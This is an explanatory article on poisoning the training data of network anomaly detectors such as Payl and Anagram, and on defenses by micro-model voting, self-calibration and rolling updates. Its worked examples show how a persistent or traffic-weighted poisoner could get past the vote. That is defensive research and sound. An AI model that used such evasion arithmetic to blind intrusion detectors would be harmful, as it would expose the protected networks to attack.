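# Cleaning the training data of anomaly detectors with micro-model voting and robust statistics

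## How attacks in the training data blind an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector is a program that builds a model of normal data and flags whatever does not fit it. Network operators use them to catch intrusions, banks to catch fraud, and factories and water plants to notice faults or sabotage. Older network security literature calls a detector that watches live traffic an anomaly sensor. The detector builds its model from examples meant to show ordinary activity, so anything harmful among them can become part of the model, and the detector will then let the same thing through.

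Researchers have proposed several ways to clean the training data or limit the damage that bad examples do. One approach splits the data by time, trains a small detector on each stretch, and discards the items that too many of the detectors flag. Another uses robust statistics, which looks for estimates that a minority of bad data cannot shift far from the true value. Both have difficulty when an attacker adds small amounts of bad data over a long time.

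### Why the training data has no labels

The usual alternative to anomaly detection is a list of signatures, which are byte patterns from known attacks. Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection program, uses such a list. A signature list cannot match an attack that nobody has catalogued (a zero-day attack), and it does badly against polymorphic attacks, whose code changes from copy to copy. In *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors*, Ciocarlie (2010) gives these failures as the reason for modeling normal behavior instead.

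Normal behavior differs from site to site, though. A model of one server's traffic fits another's poorly, and artificial traffic may resemble neither. Operators therefore train a detector on unlabeled traffic recorded at the site it will protect. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) used 500 hours of traffic from three hosts, about four million packets with content. At ten seconds per packet, an analyst would need some 11,000 hours to label them, more than five working years, and ten seconds is not long to decide whether an odd string is an attack or the random part of a cookie. Running a signature scanner over the recording is faster, but it removes only known attacks and leaves in the unknown ones that an anomaly detector is meant to catch.

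The operator trains on a recording that is probably mostly clean. For *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004), Wang and Stolfo recorded 45 hours of requests to their department's web server in August 2003 and 24 hours in September, without knowing whether either recording contained attacks. When they checked the packets their detector had flagged by hand, they found the Code Red II worm, a program that copies itself from server to server, in the September traffic. They also found attacks that used very long query strings to overflow the server's memory.

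### Contamination, poisoning and two kinds of error

Contamination is the presence of attacks or other abnormal items in training data that the defender treats as normal. It can be accidental, and *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration errors and telemetry glitches alongside deliberate attacks. Labelled data can be contaminated too. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026), a study on a water-treatment benchmark, describes attack records getting into "normal" archives through missing labels, misaligned event windows and careless merging of exports.

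Poisoning is contamination that someone places deliberately to change what the detector learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as control of part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". By that standard, the Code Red II packets were probably contamination but not poisoning, since the worm was spreading wherever it could and was not aimed at Wang and Stolfo's model. Both kinds of contamination harm the model equally, but a poisoner, unlike a worm, may time the packets to get around a cleaning method.

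The contamination ratio is the share of the training data that is abnormal. Defenders rarely know it, and Masakuna and colleagues criticize many robust methods for requiring it as an input.

A detector's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. When attacks are rare, even a very low false positive rate can produce more false alerts than there are attacks. One test set used by Cretu and colleagues held about 775,000 packets, 99 of them attack packets. A false positive rate of 0.1% on that traffic would produce about 775 false alerts, nearly eight for every attack packet.

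False positives also rise when normal activity changes. Wang and Stolfo trained their detector on August traffic and ran it on September's, and it flagged 1.3% of the packets. Many of these came from PDF files that people had begun uploading because it was application season. Such legitimate change is called concept drift. It makes training data harder to clean, because a rule that removes whatever is unusual may remove the PDF uploads along with the worm.

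Poisoning mostly lowers the detection rate, often only for the attack that the poisoner cares about. The false positive rate can stay the same, so the operator may see no sign of the poisoning. The operator also can't simply measure the damage, because a detection rate covers only attacks that somebody has identified. Cretu and colleagues note that their own figures apply only to the class of attacks they observed in their data.

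### Payl and Anagram

Much of the founding work used two detectors from Columbia University. Both examine a packet's payload, the content it carries, and ignore most of the addressing information around it.

Payl, the detector in Wang and Stolfo's paper, models byte frequencies. For each port (the number that identifies a service, such as 80 for the web) and each payload length, it computes how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs on average, and the standard deviation of that frequency. It then scores a new packet by adding up, over all 256 values,

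|x − m| / (s + α)

where x is the frequency of the byte value in the new packet, m and s are the mean and standard deviation from training, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero when a byte value never varied in training. This is a simplified form of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread. A threshold of 256 allows each byte value to stray by one standard deviation on average. Payl takes no account of the order of the bytes, so an attacker can pad a packet with ordinary characters until its frequencies look right.

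That weakness led to Anagram, which Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram* (2006), built around n-grams, runs of n consecutive bytes. During training Anagram slides a window along each payload and stores every distinct n-gram in a Bloom filter, a compact array of bits that can answer whether an item is in the set. The filter occasionally answers yes wrongly but never answers no wrongly. The score of a new packet is

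number of n-grams not in the filter / total number of n-grams in the packet

Anagram does not record how often each n-gram occurs. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 5-grams, and a packet contains perhaps a thousand, so most counts would be too small to mean much. In 90 hours of web traffic, about a third of the distinct 5-grams occurred exactly once. Omitting the counts also reduced false positives in one test by Wang and colleagues. With the threshold low enough to detect every attack, the false positive rate was 0.006% for 5-grams without counts and 0.089% with them.

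The drawback is that a single occurrence in training counts as much as a million. For example, suppose the training data is the single request "GET /home", which contains seven 3-grams, from "GET" to "ome". The attack is "GET /cmd=wget", a shorter request similar to a real attack in the Anagram paper that used the download command wget to plant a program on servers running the phpBB forum software. The detector flags any score above 0.4, the threshold that Cretu and colleagues used for Anagram.

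| Request | Score after clean training | Score after one attack packet joins the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GET /homes (harmless) | 1 of 8 new = 0.13 | 1 of 8 new = 0.13 |
| GET /cmd=wget (the attack) | 8 of 11 new = 0.73 | 0 of 11 new = 0 |
| GET /cmd=curl (a variant) | 8 of 11 new = 0.73 | 4 of 11 new = 0.36 |

A single copy of the attack in the training data lowers its score from 0.73 to zero. The variant also drops below the threshold, although it was never in the training data. A stricter threshold would not help, because the attack now scores lower than a harmless new request. The same effect appeared outside the toy example, in the 2008 tests, where Anagram detected none of the attack packets when trained on uncleaned traffic.

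Payl is harder to poison with one packet, because it averages over the training packets of each length. If a byte value makes up 1% of a normal payload, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 21% of the attack payload, the attack lies 20 standard deviations from the mean on that byte. If attack packets come to form 5% of the training packets of that length, the mean rises to 2% and the standard deviation to about 4.5 points, so the same attack is only about 4 standard deviations out. Most of the harm comes from the larger standard deviation, not the shifted mean. That 5% may be thousands of packets for a common payload length but only a handful for a rare one.

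### What the attacker can and cannot do

In most of this work, the attacker is an outsider who can send data to the system. A public web server accepts requests from anyone, and the detector records them, so the attacker can insert training data without breaking in. The attacker also does not need to tamper with labels, as many attacks on ordinary classifiers do, because the training procedure treats everything it receives as normal.

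The attacker also chooses when to send the data and may know how the defense works. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with gray-box attackers in between. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, recommends assuming full knowledge when evaluating defenses because it gives the worst case, even though it is often unrealistic. Here, the worst case includes an attacker who knows how long each time slice is and how many votes it takes to discard a packet.

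The attacker cannot edit the detector. NIST lists control of the model and control of the source code as capabilities separate from control of the training data, and an attacker who had either would have little need to poison the data. The attacker also cannot set timestamps, because the recording system stamps each packet on arrival. Poisoned packets dated March therefore have to arrive in March, and defenses that split the data by time depend on this. The assumption is weaker where the training data comes from an archive that an intruder might reach, and Ozbek and colleagues count tampering with stored plant records among the realistic ways to corrupt training data.

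A training attack changes the model itself, whereas a mimicry attack disguises the malicious packet to resemble what the model already accepts. Wang and colleagues thought in 2006 that a training attack would need some luck, since the packets had to arrive while the detector was in training mode. That is fair for a detector that trains once, but an attacker gets a new chance every week if the detector retrains weekly to keep up with concept drift.

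### A burst of poison or a steady trickle

Cretu and colleagues observe that attacks tend to cluster in time. A worm, for example, floods the network for a while, then fades as administrators quarantine and patch the infected machines. Most stretches of a long recording should therefore contain no trace of any particular attack. The researchers allow for exceptions, such as a denial-of-service attack that swamps the site with traffic, or the propagation phase of a fast worm such as Slammer.

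A deliberate poisoner has no reason to stop after a short burst. Cretu and colleagues call it a long-lasting training attack when the same attack content recurs in most or all stretches of the recording. Such an attack differs from a burst in its duration, the time between the first poisoned item and the last, which the contamination ratio does not measure. Five hundred poisoned packets among four million make a ratio of about one in 8,000, whether they all arrive within one hour or one arrives every hour for 500 hours. In the first case, a detector trained on any other hour is not exposed to the attack, while in the second, every hour contains a copy, and one copy is enough to blind Anagram to it. At one packet an hour, six months of poisoning takes fewer than 4,500 packets.

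### Where a defender can step in

The most direct remedy is sanitization, which removes suspect items before the final detector is fitted. It changes only the data, so it works with any detector, which is Masakuna and colleagues' main argument for it. Wang and Stolfo had already proposed a simple version, which is to train on all the data, score that data with the resulting model, remove the outliers and train again. They assumed that attack packets are a minority and look different from the rest. But the model that does the scoring was itself trained on the attack. With Payl the attack may still stand out, as in the example above, though less than it should. With Anagram the method cannot work, because every training packet scores zero against a model that contains all its n-grams. Cleaning Anagram's data requires a model fitted without the packet in question, or at least without other copies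 of the same attack.

A defender can instead leave the data as it is and change how the model is fitted, so that bad items have little influence on the result. Cinà and colleagues call this robust training and classify it separately from sanitization. With robust training, the defender doesn't have to make a final decision about every doubtful item in advance. But a robust method usually works with only one type of model, so an operator who changes detectors has to start over.

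Both remedies use only the training data. If an attack is present throughout that data, the data may contain nothing that distinguishes it from normal traffic. The defender then needs information from elsewhere, such as other sites or lists of known attacks. Wang and colleagues built a second Bloom filter from Snort's rules and about 500 virus samples, and dropped any training packet with more than 5% of its n-grams in that filter. They also proposed a shadow server, a heavily monitored copy of the real server that is slower but can detect when a request does damage. During training, Anagram would receive only requests that drew a normal response from the shadow server. After training, the shadow server could handle just the flagged traffic, so a false positive would cause a short delay and take none of an analyst's time. If the shadow server is 20% slower, a false positive rate of 5% adds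 only 1% to the average response time.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither source is complete. The list of bad n-grams misses poison that reuses no known attack code. The shadow server can also miss poison in the body of a web form, because the server may respond to it normally.

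## Training small models on slices of time and letting them vote

Finding an attack hidden in the training data requires a detector trained on a day when that attack was absent, but the operator does not know which days were clean. *Data Sanitization*, a 2007 workshop paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, proposed training a separate small detector on each stretch of the recorded traffic and having all of them vote on each packet. Cretu and colleagues tested the same algorithm more fully in 2008.

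### From slices to a cleaned model

The method needs only a detector that can label a single item, such as a packet, as normal or abnormal. How the detector reaches its answer does not matter. The operator then goes through these steps:

1. Cut the training data into N slices, each covering a period of length g. With g set to three hours, a 300-hour recording gives 100 slices.
2. Train one detector on each slice. These are the micro-models.
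3. Test every item P against every micro-model. The label Lᵢ is 1 if micro-model i flags the item and 0 if it accepts it.
4. Combine the labels into a score between 0 and 1, where wᵢ is the weight of micro-model i and W is the sum of all the weights:

   SCORE(P) = (1/W) Σ wᵢLᵢ

5. Keep the item if its score is at most V, the voting threshold, and remove it otherwise.
6. Train one new detector on the items kept (the sanitized model) and another on the items removed (the abnormal model).

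If all the weights are equal, the score is the share of micro-models that flag the item. Cretu and colleagues also tried weighting each micro-model by the number of packets in its slice. A micro-model from a quiet night is trained on little of the site's normal traffic and will probably flag many harmless packets, which is a reason to give its vote less weight. Weighted voting did slightly better in their tests.

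The sanitized model is the one deployed. The abnormal model is mostly a by-product at this stage, but it had one use with Anagram, whose model is a set of n-grams. The researchers deleted from the sanitized model every n-gram that also appeared in the abnormal one, because another packet that survived the vote could otherwise have reintroduced pieces of an attack.

The micro-models can vote on the same items used to train them, which Ciocarlie calls introspection, or on items from a second recording. A second recording suits an operator who cannot store weeks of raw traffic, because the operator can train each micro-model as the packets arrive, then discard the packets and keep only the far smaller micro-model. Cretu and colleagues tested this version because they considered it the harder case. With this version, requests for a page added to the site after the last micro-model is finished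 may be new to every micro-model, in which case the vote will remove them all.

Combining models trained on different parts of a data set is an old idea in machine learning, but the parts are often random samples, which would work badly here. Suppose a worm leaves 200 packets in a single three-hour slice. If the operator split the whole recording at random into 100 parts, about 87 of them would contain at least one of those packets, and one is enough for Anagram to learn the attack. Splitting by time would leave 99 of the 100 parts clean. Random parts make more sense where no two anomalies look alike. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses them for photographs of factory products, whose defects vary widely. Its method, like that of Masakuna and colleagues (2026), still cleans the data in a separate stage before training the final detector.

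### How many slices an attack can occupy

The vote relies on the assumption that any one attack appears in only a few slices. Suppose an attack is present in a share p of them, and that all votes count equally. The micro-models from those slices have learned the attack as normal and accept it. If all the others flag it, its score is 1 − p. The vote removes the attack when 1 − p is greater than V, which is the same as

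p < 1 − V

Cretu and colleagues write this as 1 − V > Nₚ, where Nₚ is the largest share of micro-models that the operator expects any single attack to poison. The operator has to guess Nₚ because the data has no labels. The researchers suggested that unusually high or low entropy, a measure of how varied the data is, might indicate a recording in which the assumption fails, but they left that for later work.

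Here is an example with ten slices, equal votes and V = 0.45. For simplicity, it assumes that each micro-model accepts an item only if its own slice contained something similar.

| Item | Slices that contain it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the home page | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | kept |
| Request for a page with few visitors | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | kept |
| Attack that comes in one burst | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | removed |
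| PDF upload during application season | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | removed |
| Attack that the sender keeps repeating | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | kept |

The burst is in two slices, so eight of the ten micro-models flag it and the vote removes it. The vote would still remove it if it were in five slices, but not six. The vote also removes the PDF uploads, which are as rare as the burst, and keeps the repeated attack, which is as common as the page with few visitors. The score measures how widely something is spread over time, not whether it is harmful, so the method depends on harmful traffic usually being less spread out than harmless traffic.

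Voting can fail to remove an attack that is in fewer slices than the simple condition requires, because that condition holds only if every clean micro-model flags the attack. Payl models only byte frequencies and can miss an attack that was not in its training data. If a share q of the clean micro-models miss it, the score drops to (1 − p)(1 − q). With V = 0.45 and q = 0.3, an attack survives once it is in about 36% of the slices, compared with 55% under the simple condition.

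Weighting the votes also changes the limit, which then depends on the share of packets rather than the share of slices. Suppose eight of the ten slices hold 10,000 packets each, while the two that contain the burst hold 60,000 each. The eight clean micro-models then have only 80,000 of the 200,000 votes, so the burst scores 0.4 and stays in the training data. An attacker could aim for the busiest hours, or make an hour busy by sending a lot of harmless traffic along with the attack. Cretu and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility makes the small advantage of weighted voting look less attractive against anyone who knows how the votes work.

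An attacker who knows V and g can also work out how many slices an attack must appear in to pass the vote. With 100 slices, equal votes and V = 0.45, it must appear in at least 55. When Cretu and colleagues put an attack packet into every slice, the attack passed the vote.

### Results on three university servers

The 500 hours of test traffic came from three servers in Columbia's computer science department. The www server hosted the department's home page, a staff and student directory, and a search tool. The www1 server led to the students' home pages, and the lists server ran the mailing lists. The researchers trained 100 micro-models, one on each three-hour slice of the first 300 hours. The micro-models then voted on the next 100 hours to build the sanitized model, which the researchers tested on the last 100. They then swapped the last two blocks and repeated the test.

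The test traffic contained 99 attack packets on www1, 70 on www and 81 on lists. The recordings contained four related attacks on the phpBB forum software, known as mirela, cbac, nikon and criman. The table gives average results for values of V between 0.15 and 0.45, where detection was best. The rows marked "Snort" show results for a version of Anagram that did not use voting and relied on a model of known attacks built from Snort's signatures.

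| Detector | Server | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, uncleaned | www1 | 0% | 0.07% |
| | www | 0% | 0.01% |
| | lists | 0% | 0.04% |
| Anagram with Snort | www1 | 20.20% | 0.04% |
| | www | 17.14% | 0.29% |
| | lists | 18.51% | 0.05% |
| Anagram, cleaned by vote | www1 | 100% | 0.10% |
| | www | 100% | 0.34% |
| | lists | 100% | 0.10% |
| Payl, uncleaned | www1 | 0% | 0.84% |
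| | www | 40% | 6.02% |
| | lists | 64.19% | 64.14% |
| Payl, cleaned by vote | www1 | 76.76% | 6.64% |
| | www | 61% | 10.43% |
| | lists | 86.54% | 2.40% |

Anagram went from detecting nothing to detecting every attack packet on all three servers. This added few false alerts on www1, where Cretu and colleagues counted 544 before cleaning and 776 after, or roughly two more per hour. The proportional increase was much larger on www, where the false positive rate rose from 0.01% to 0.34%, or from fewer than 100 false alerts in 100 hours to about 2,200. The Snort rows show that signatures of known attacks would have achieved little on the same traffic.

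The results for Payl are much weaker. On www1 it detected 76 of the 99 attack packets after cleaning, but it also flagged 6.64% of the harmless traffic, which produced about 51,000 false alerts. An analyst would read about 680 alerts for each real attack. (The workshop paper gives 70,392 false alerts, which does not match its own percentage.) On www the ratio of detection rate to false positive rate got slightly worse, from 6.64 to 5.84. Cretu and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to Payl's design. They say some attack packets had byte frequencies close to the site's own, so cleaning the training data cannot help Payl detect them.

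Payl's false positives fell sharply only on the lists server, where its profile for 161-byte packets had caused most of them. Voting marked all packets of that length as abnormal and removed them from the training data. Payl then used the nearest remaining profile, for 178 bytes, which happened to fit better. The gain is real for that server, but there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

The researchers report a fivefold rise in the average detection rate. Averaging both detectors over all three servers in the table supports this, giving 17% before cleaning and 87% after. But much of the rise comes from Anagram starting at zero, and the 250 attack packets represent only four attacks on one program. Catching all of them is good evidence that the vote can remove a recurring attack from real traffic, but much weaker evidence of how many different kinds of attack the method would remove.

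To test a wider range of attacks, Cretu and colleagues injected worms into the traffic: Code Red, Code Red II, one that attacked the WebDAV file-sharing extension and one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Detectors trained on the cleaned data recognized every copy. But the vote depends on each attack appearing in only a small fraction of the slices, and the researchers placed the worms that way, so the experiment didn't test that assumption.

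The researchers chose V using the detection results, which probably flatters the method, since an operator with unlabeled traffic cannot do the same. The same range worked on three quite different servers, which is some reassurance, and Ciocarlie later developed a way to set both V and g without labels. The researchers could also count only the attacks they had recognized, so any other attack that the detector flagged would appear in the table as a false positive.

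### Choosing the slice length, the threshold and the number of micro-models

Very short slices contain too little traffic to show what is normal, so their micro-models flag harmless packets. Long slices leave fewer micro-models, so a brief attack poisons a larger share of them. If a 300-hour recording is cut into three-hour slices, a six-hour attack can touch at most three of the hundred slices. With 48-hour slices there would be only about six micro-models, and an attack that crossed a boundary would poison two of them, a third of the vote.

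Cretu and colleagues tried slice lengths from one hour to the full 300 hours. Three hours gave the best results with both detectors, although at V = 0.45 Anagram did just as well with any length from three to twelve hours. This is surprising because the servers' traffic differed so much. At the rates in the test data, a three-hour slice held about 23,000 packets on www1 and fewer than 800 on lists. Payl is more sensitive to the amount of data because it builds a separate profile for each packet length, and each profile needs enough examples.

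The voting threshold V sets how common an item has to be to stay in the training data. With 100 equal votes, an item stays only if at least 85 micro-models accept it at V = 0.15, or at least 55 at V = 0.45. A low threshold therefore forces an attacker to poison more slices, but it also removes more harmless traffic. With three-hour slices, Anagram could achieve full detection on www1 at any threshold from 0.15 to 0.45.

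The detector's threshold also matters, because each vote depends on it. When the researchers raised Anagram's threshold above the usual 0.4, the micro-models flagged less, the sanitized model grew and the false positive rate fell. They advise against raising it far, since the detection rate eventually falls too.

More micro-models generally helped. In *STAND*, an earlier version of the 2008 paper, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2007) reran the www1 test with only a block of the 100 micro-models, starting at a random point in the recording. They used Anagram with weighted votes and V = 0.45.

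| Micro-models in the vote | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.10% |
| 75 | 100% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 100% | 0.13% |
| 25 | 91.91% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.32% |

With a single micro-model, the final detector flags almost everything, so its perfect detection rate is worthless. Ten micro-models are enough for a usable detector, and the false positive rate keeps falling as more are added. The detection rate is perfect with ten but, oddly, lower with 25. Ciocarlie attributes such variation to the random starting point, which suggests that a vote among few micro-models depends a good deal on which hours it covers.

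### The loss of rare but harmless traffic

Cretu and colleagues warned in 2007 that cleaning might raise the false positive rate, because the vote removes rare legitimate events along with the attacks. They also saw a benefit in removing some of these events. Web cookies and submitted forms often contain random strings, which carry no useful information about the site and fill the model with fragments that an attack might match by chance. This argument is convincing for random strings but less so for a page that people use once a month, which the detector should treat as normal.

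In *Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection*, Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues later ran Anagram with micro-model cleaning on traffic from production web servers at Columbia and George Mason University in late 2010. They looked only at the part of a web address that holds the user's input, after removing digits and converting capitals to lower case. On its own, the Columbia detector produced about 83 new distinct alerts a day, including both real attacks and false alarms. That is a lot to review for one server, though far fewer than Payl would have produced.

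The researchers examined the false alarms that more than one server shared. Some came from a Microsoft Office plug-in for Internet Explorer that sent requests regardless of what the user was doing. Most of the distinct false alarms came from the administration pages of WordPress blogs that hardly anyone used. In both cases the requests were harmless but too rare to be included in the sanitized model.

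In the same trial, data submitted through web forms varied so much that Anagram could not model it properly, so Boggs and colleagues left it out. It made up only 0.34% of requests, but attackers can use forms too. In some periods the micro-models' vote also accepted everything, which left the abnormal model empty. There may have been nothing to remove, but the vote would give the same result if attacks had been in most of the slices.

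Ciocarlie found a simple way to reduce false alarms using the server's own replies. A web server returns an error page when a request is malformed or asks for something that does not exist, and about 6% of the replies from www1 in one 24-hour period were errors. Ciocarlie removed the requests that caused these errors before the vote and put them into the abnormal model. On about 85 hours of traffic, this cut the number of false alerts from 181 to 120. The filter works best on attacks that fail, because a compromised server may well return a normal page.

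### Checking alerts with a shadow sensor

Another way to deal with false positives is to accept them and have a machine check every alert. Cretu and colleagues send each flagged packet to a shadow sensor, a version of the monitored shadow server that Wang and colleagues had proposed for Anagram. The design comes from *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005). If the shadow detects an attack, the system undoes whatever the request changed.

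The average response time depends on how often the detector raises a false alarm:

l′ = l(1 − fp) + l · O · fp

Here l is the ordinary response time, fp is the false positive rate, and O is the time the shadow takes as a multiple of the ordinary time. The formula leaves out real attacks, which are too few to affect the average.

Cretu and colleagues estimated the delay for two existing monitoring systems from published overheads, without running the combined system to measure it. STEM, which instruments the whole program, makes the Apache web server about 44 times slower. The lighter DYBOC, from Anagnostakis and colleagues, adds about 20%, so O is 1.2. For cleaned Anagram on www1 with STEM, the sum is 0.999 + 44 × 0.001 = 1.043, an average delay of 4.3%. For cleaned Payl on the same server, the average response takes 3.86 times as long with STEM but only 1.3% longer with DYBOC. The printed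 figure of 1.462 for cleaned Anagram on www with STEM seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 1.146.

The average delay also doesn't show how unevenly delays fall on users. Under STEM, a flagged request takes 44 times as long as usual, and the detector will repeatedly flag the same rare but harmless requests. The owner of a little-used blog, for example, might find the administration pages slow every time.

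The shadow has to stay synchronized with the real server, which Cretu and colleagues describe as difficult in many settings. It also recognizes only the classes of attack that its monitoring code can detect, so they do not recommend using it alone to clean training data. It would miss other attacks and all traffic that is merely unusual.

Because the shadow sensor makes false alarms less harmful, an operator could use a stricter vote. Lowering V from 0.45 to 0.15 would mean an attacker had to reach 85 of 100 slices instead of 55. But an attack that reached that many would become part of the sanitized model. The detector would no longer flag it, so it would go to the real server without passing through the shadow.

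## Choosing slice length and threshold without labels, and keeping the model current

In the 2008 tests, the researchers had used known attacks to choose the slice length g and the voting threshold V. Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), calculated both settings from the traffic itself and then kept the model current by replacing old micro-models with new ones. (Cretu, Cretu-Ciocarlie and Ciocarlie are the same researcher.)

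### Ending a slice when little new content arrives

The 2009 method ends a slice once the traffic stops bringing in much that is new. It divides the traffic into ten-minute windows and calculates for each window i

Lᵢ = rᵢ / Nᵢ

where rᵢ is the number of distinct 5-grams that appear for the first time in that window, and Nᵢ is the number of distinct 5-grams since the slice began. L is an estimate of how likely the next content is to be new. It always starts at 1, because everything in the opening window is new. If a slice holds 50,000 distinct 5-grams after an hour and the next window adds 2,000, L is 2,000/52,000, or about 0.04.

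The program fits a straight line to the last ten values of L. It ends the slice when the slope is between −0.01 and 0.01 per window and the standard deviation of the ten values is below 0.1, then restarts the count from zero. The standard deviation limit is needed because values that swing up and down can still produce a flat line. Ten windows last 6,000 seconds, so no slice can be shorter than an hour and 40 minutes.

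Over 300 hours, the slices averaged 8,562 seconds (about 2 hours 22 minutes) on www1 and 8,452 seconds on lists, with standard deviations of about 21 and 14 minutes. That is close to the three hours that had worked best when chosen by hand. Oddly, the two averages are nearly the same even though www1 had about 30 times as much traffic. The stopping rule probably explains part of this. If every window brought the same amount of content and none of it repeated, L would run 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the slope would come within the limit after 16 windows, or 2 hours 40 minutes. Steady traffic of almost any kind therefore gives a slice of roughly two to three hours, so slice length may depend less on the site than it appears to.

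### Finding the threshold from the scores

To choose V, the method looks at how the packets' scores are distributed. Let P(V) be the number of packets with a score of at most V. Every micro-model accepts the P(0) packets that score zero, so V makes no difference to them. The remaining packets are disputed, and the share of them that a given threshold would keep is

p(V) = (P(V) − P(0)) / (P(1) − P(0))

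The method picks the V that maximizes p(V) − V. A low V is strict, and a high p(V) means the vote keeps most of the disputed packets, so raising V past this maximum lets in few additional packets. On www1, fewer than about 2% of packets were disputed.

If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, p(V) would equal V and the difference would be zero everywhere. A small maximum difference is therefore a sign that the vote is not separating common packets from rare ones. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that the slice length may be wrong or that the detector may be insensitive to the differences in the data. They want the system to report this to the operator, but they don't say how small the maximum must be to trigger a report.

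The method chose V = 0.35 on www1 and V = 0.02 on lists. If votes are equal and every clean micro-model flags the attack, an attacker would have to get the attack into 65% of the slices on www1 but 98% on lists. The calculation does not include how long an attack might last, so the difference in protection is a by-product of how the two sites' scores were distributed.

### What automatic settings cost

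The researchers compared the automatic settings with the best ones found by hand, using Anagram.

| Settings | www1: detection rate | www1: false positive rate | lists: detection rate | lists: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Chosen by hand | 100% | 0.10% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Automatic | 92.92% | 0.16% | 100% | 0.10% |

Automation did not worsen results on lists. On www1, the automated detector missed seven of the 99 attack packets and raised roughly 460 more false alerts in 100 hours than it did with manual settings. The automatic choice of slice length, rather than of the threshold V, seems to be responsible. Detection stayed at 100% when the researchers fixed the slices at one, three or six hours and V was set automatically, but it was 94.94% or 92.92% when the slice length was set automatically and they set V by hand.

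This is a small loss for a method that needs no labels. But someone still had to choose the ten-minute window, the ten points and the two limits, and the researchers set the limits using the same traffic they tested on. They tried the method only with Anagram, which suits a rule based on counting new n-grams, and left Payl and other detectors for later.

### Replacing old micro-models

Because of concept drift, a model fitted once goes out of date. Maggi, Robertson and colleagues, in *Protecting a Moving Target* (2009), distinguish drift from noise. A model of a form field's length, for example, learns a mean and a variance, and small variations around the mean do no harm. If a new version of the software accepts longer entries, the lengths settle around a different mean, and the old model keeps flagging them until somebody retrains it.

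Such changes are common. Maggi and colleagues visited a page on each of 2,264 public websites every hour from late January to mid-April 2009. The number of forms on the page changed at least once on 40.72% of the sites, and the number of input fields changed on 29.15%.

Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues handle drift with a rolling set of 25 micro-models. When a slice ends, its micro-model replaces the oldest one. All 25 then vote on the packets from their own slices, the program recalculates V, and a new sanitized model goes into use immediately. They say the 25 micro-models cover about 75 hours, which is correct for three-hour slices, but at the automatic slice lengths the set covers about 60 hours.

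An update on www1 took a little over six minutes on a four-core computer, so it finished well before the next slice ended. But the operator has to store the raw packets from all 25 slices, about 11 megabytes per slice on www1, because each new micro-model votes on the old packets too.

The vote also delays the acceptance of new traffic. With equal votes and V = 0.35, requests for a new page stay in the training data only once 17 of the 25 micro-models accept them. That takes about 40 hours, and the detector may flag the requests during that time. An attacker who keeps sending the same poison has to wait just as long for it to stay in the training data. In *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues also warn of a delay, which depends on how fast the traffic changes relative to the slice length.

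The 2009 study measured the benefit of updating by comparing the updated models with a static one, the first sanitized model left unchanged. The traffic changed little over the original 500 hours, and updating made little difference.

| Model | www1: detection rate | www1: false positive rate | lists: detection rate | lists: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 94.68% | 0.61% | 100% | 0.13% |
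| Updated | 98.37% | 0.62% | 100% | 0.26% |

Updating caught a few more attack packets on www1 but doubled the false positive rate on lists. The researchers attribute the increase to abrupt changes in V, which sometimes produced a stricter model. In some slices on www1, both kinds of model flagged up to 30% of packets, mostly binary media files, which look random to Anagram. The researchers recommend sending these files to a specialized detector.

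The benefit was much clearer on www1 traffic recorded months later. Both the static and updated models raised more alerts at first. As the updated models adapted, their alert rate fell below 1%, while the static model's stayed at about 7%. This is good evidence that a static model becomes impractical, though it comes from one server. The researchers counted alerts but gave no detection rate, and a model that had learned an attack as normal would also raise fewer alerts.

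To shorten the delay, Ciocarlie proposes grouping similar micro-models and letting the newest in each group vote for the whole group. Ciocarlie did not test this, and it might make poisoning easier. A single attack packet is unlikely to change which group a micro-model belongs to, so an attacker who got one into the newest slice could make the poisoned micro-model vote in place of several older, clean ones.

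A rolling window has the advantage that a poisoned slice loses all influence, through both its micro-model and its packets, once it is 25 updates old. Some newer detectors lack this protection. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists continual learning, ensembles, periodic retraining and incremental updates among the current ways of adapting to drift. In continual learning, a detector learns new traffic while trying to retain what it learned before, often by storing old examples and reusing them at each update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted example in that store affects every later update.

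An operator could also retrain only when a drift detector, a program that compares new data with the training data, reports a change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common drift detectors can miss drift that follows certain patterns. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) adds that a defense that waits to measure drift always responds late to an attacker who chooses when the change happens.

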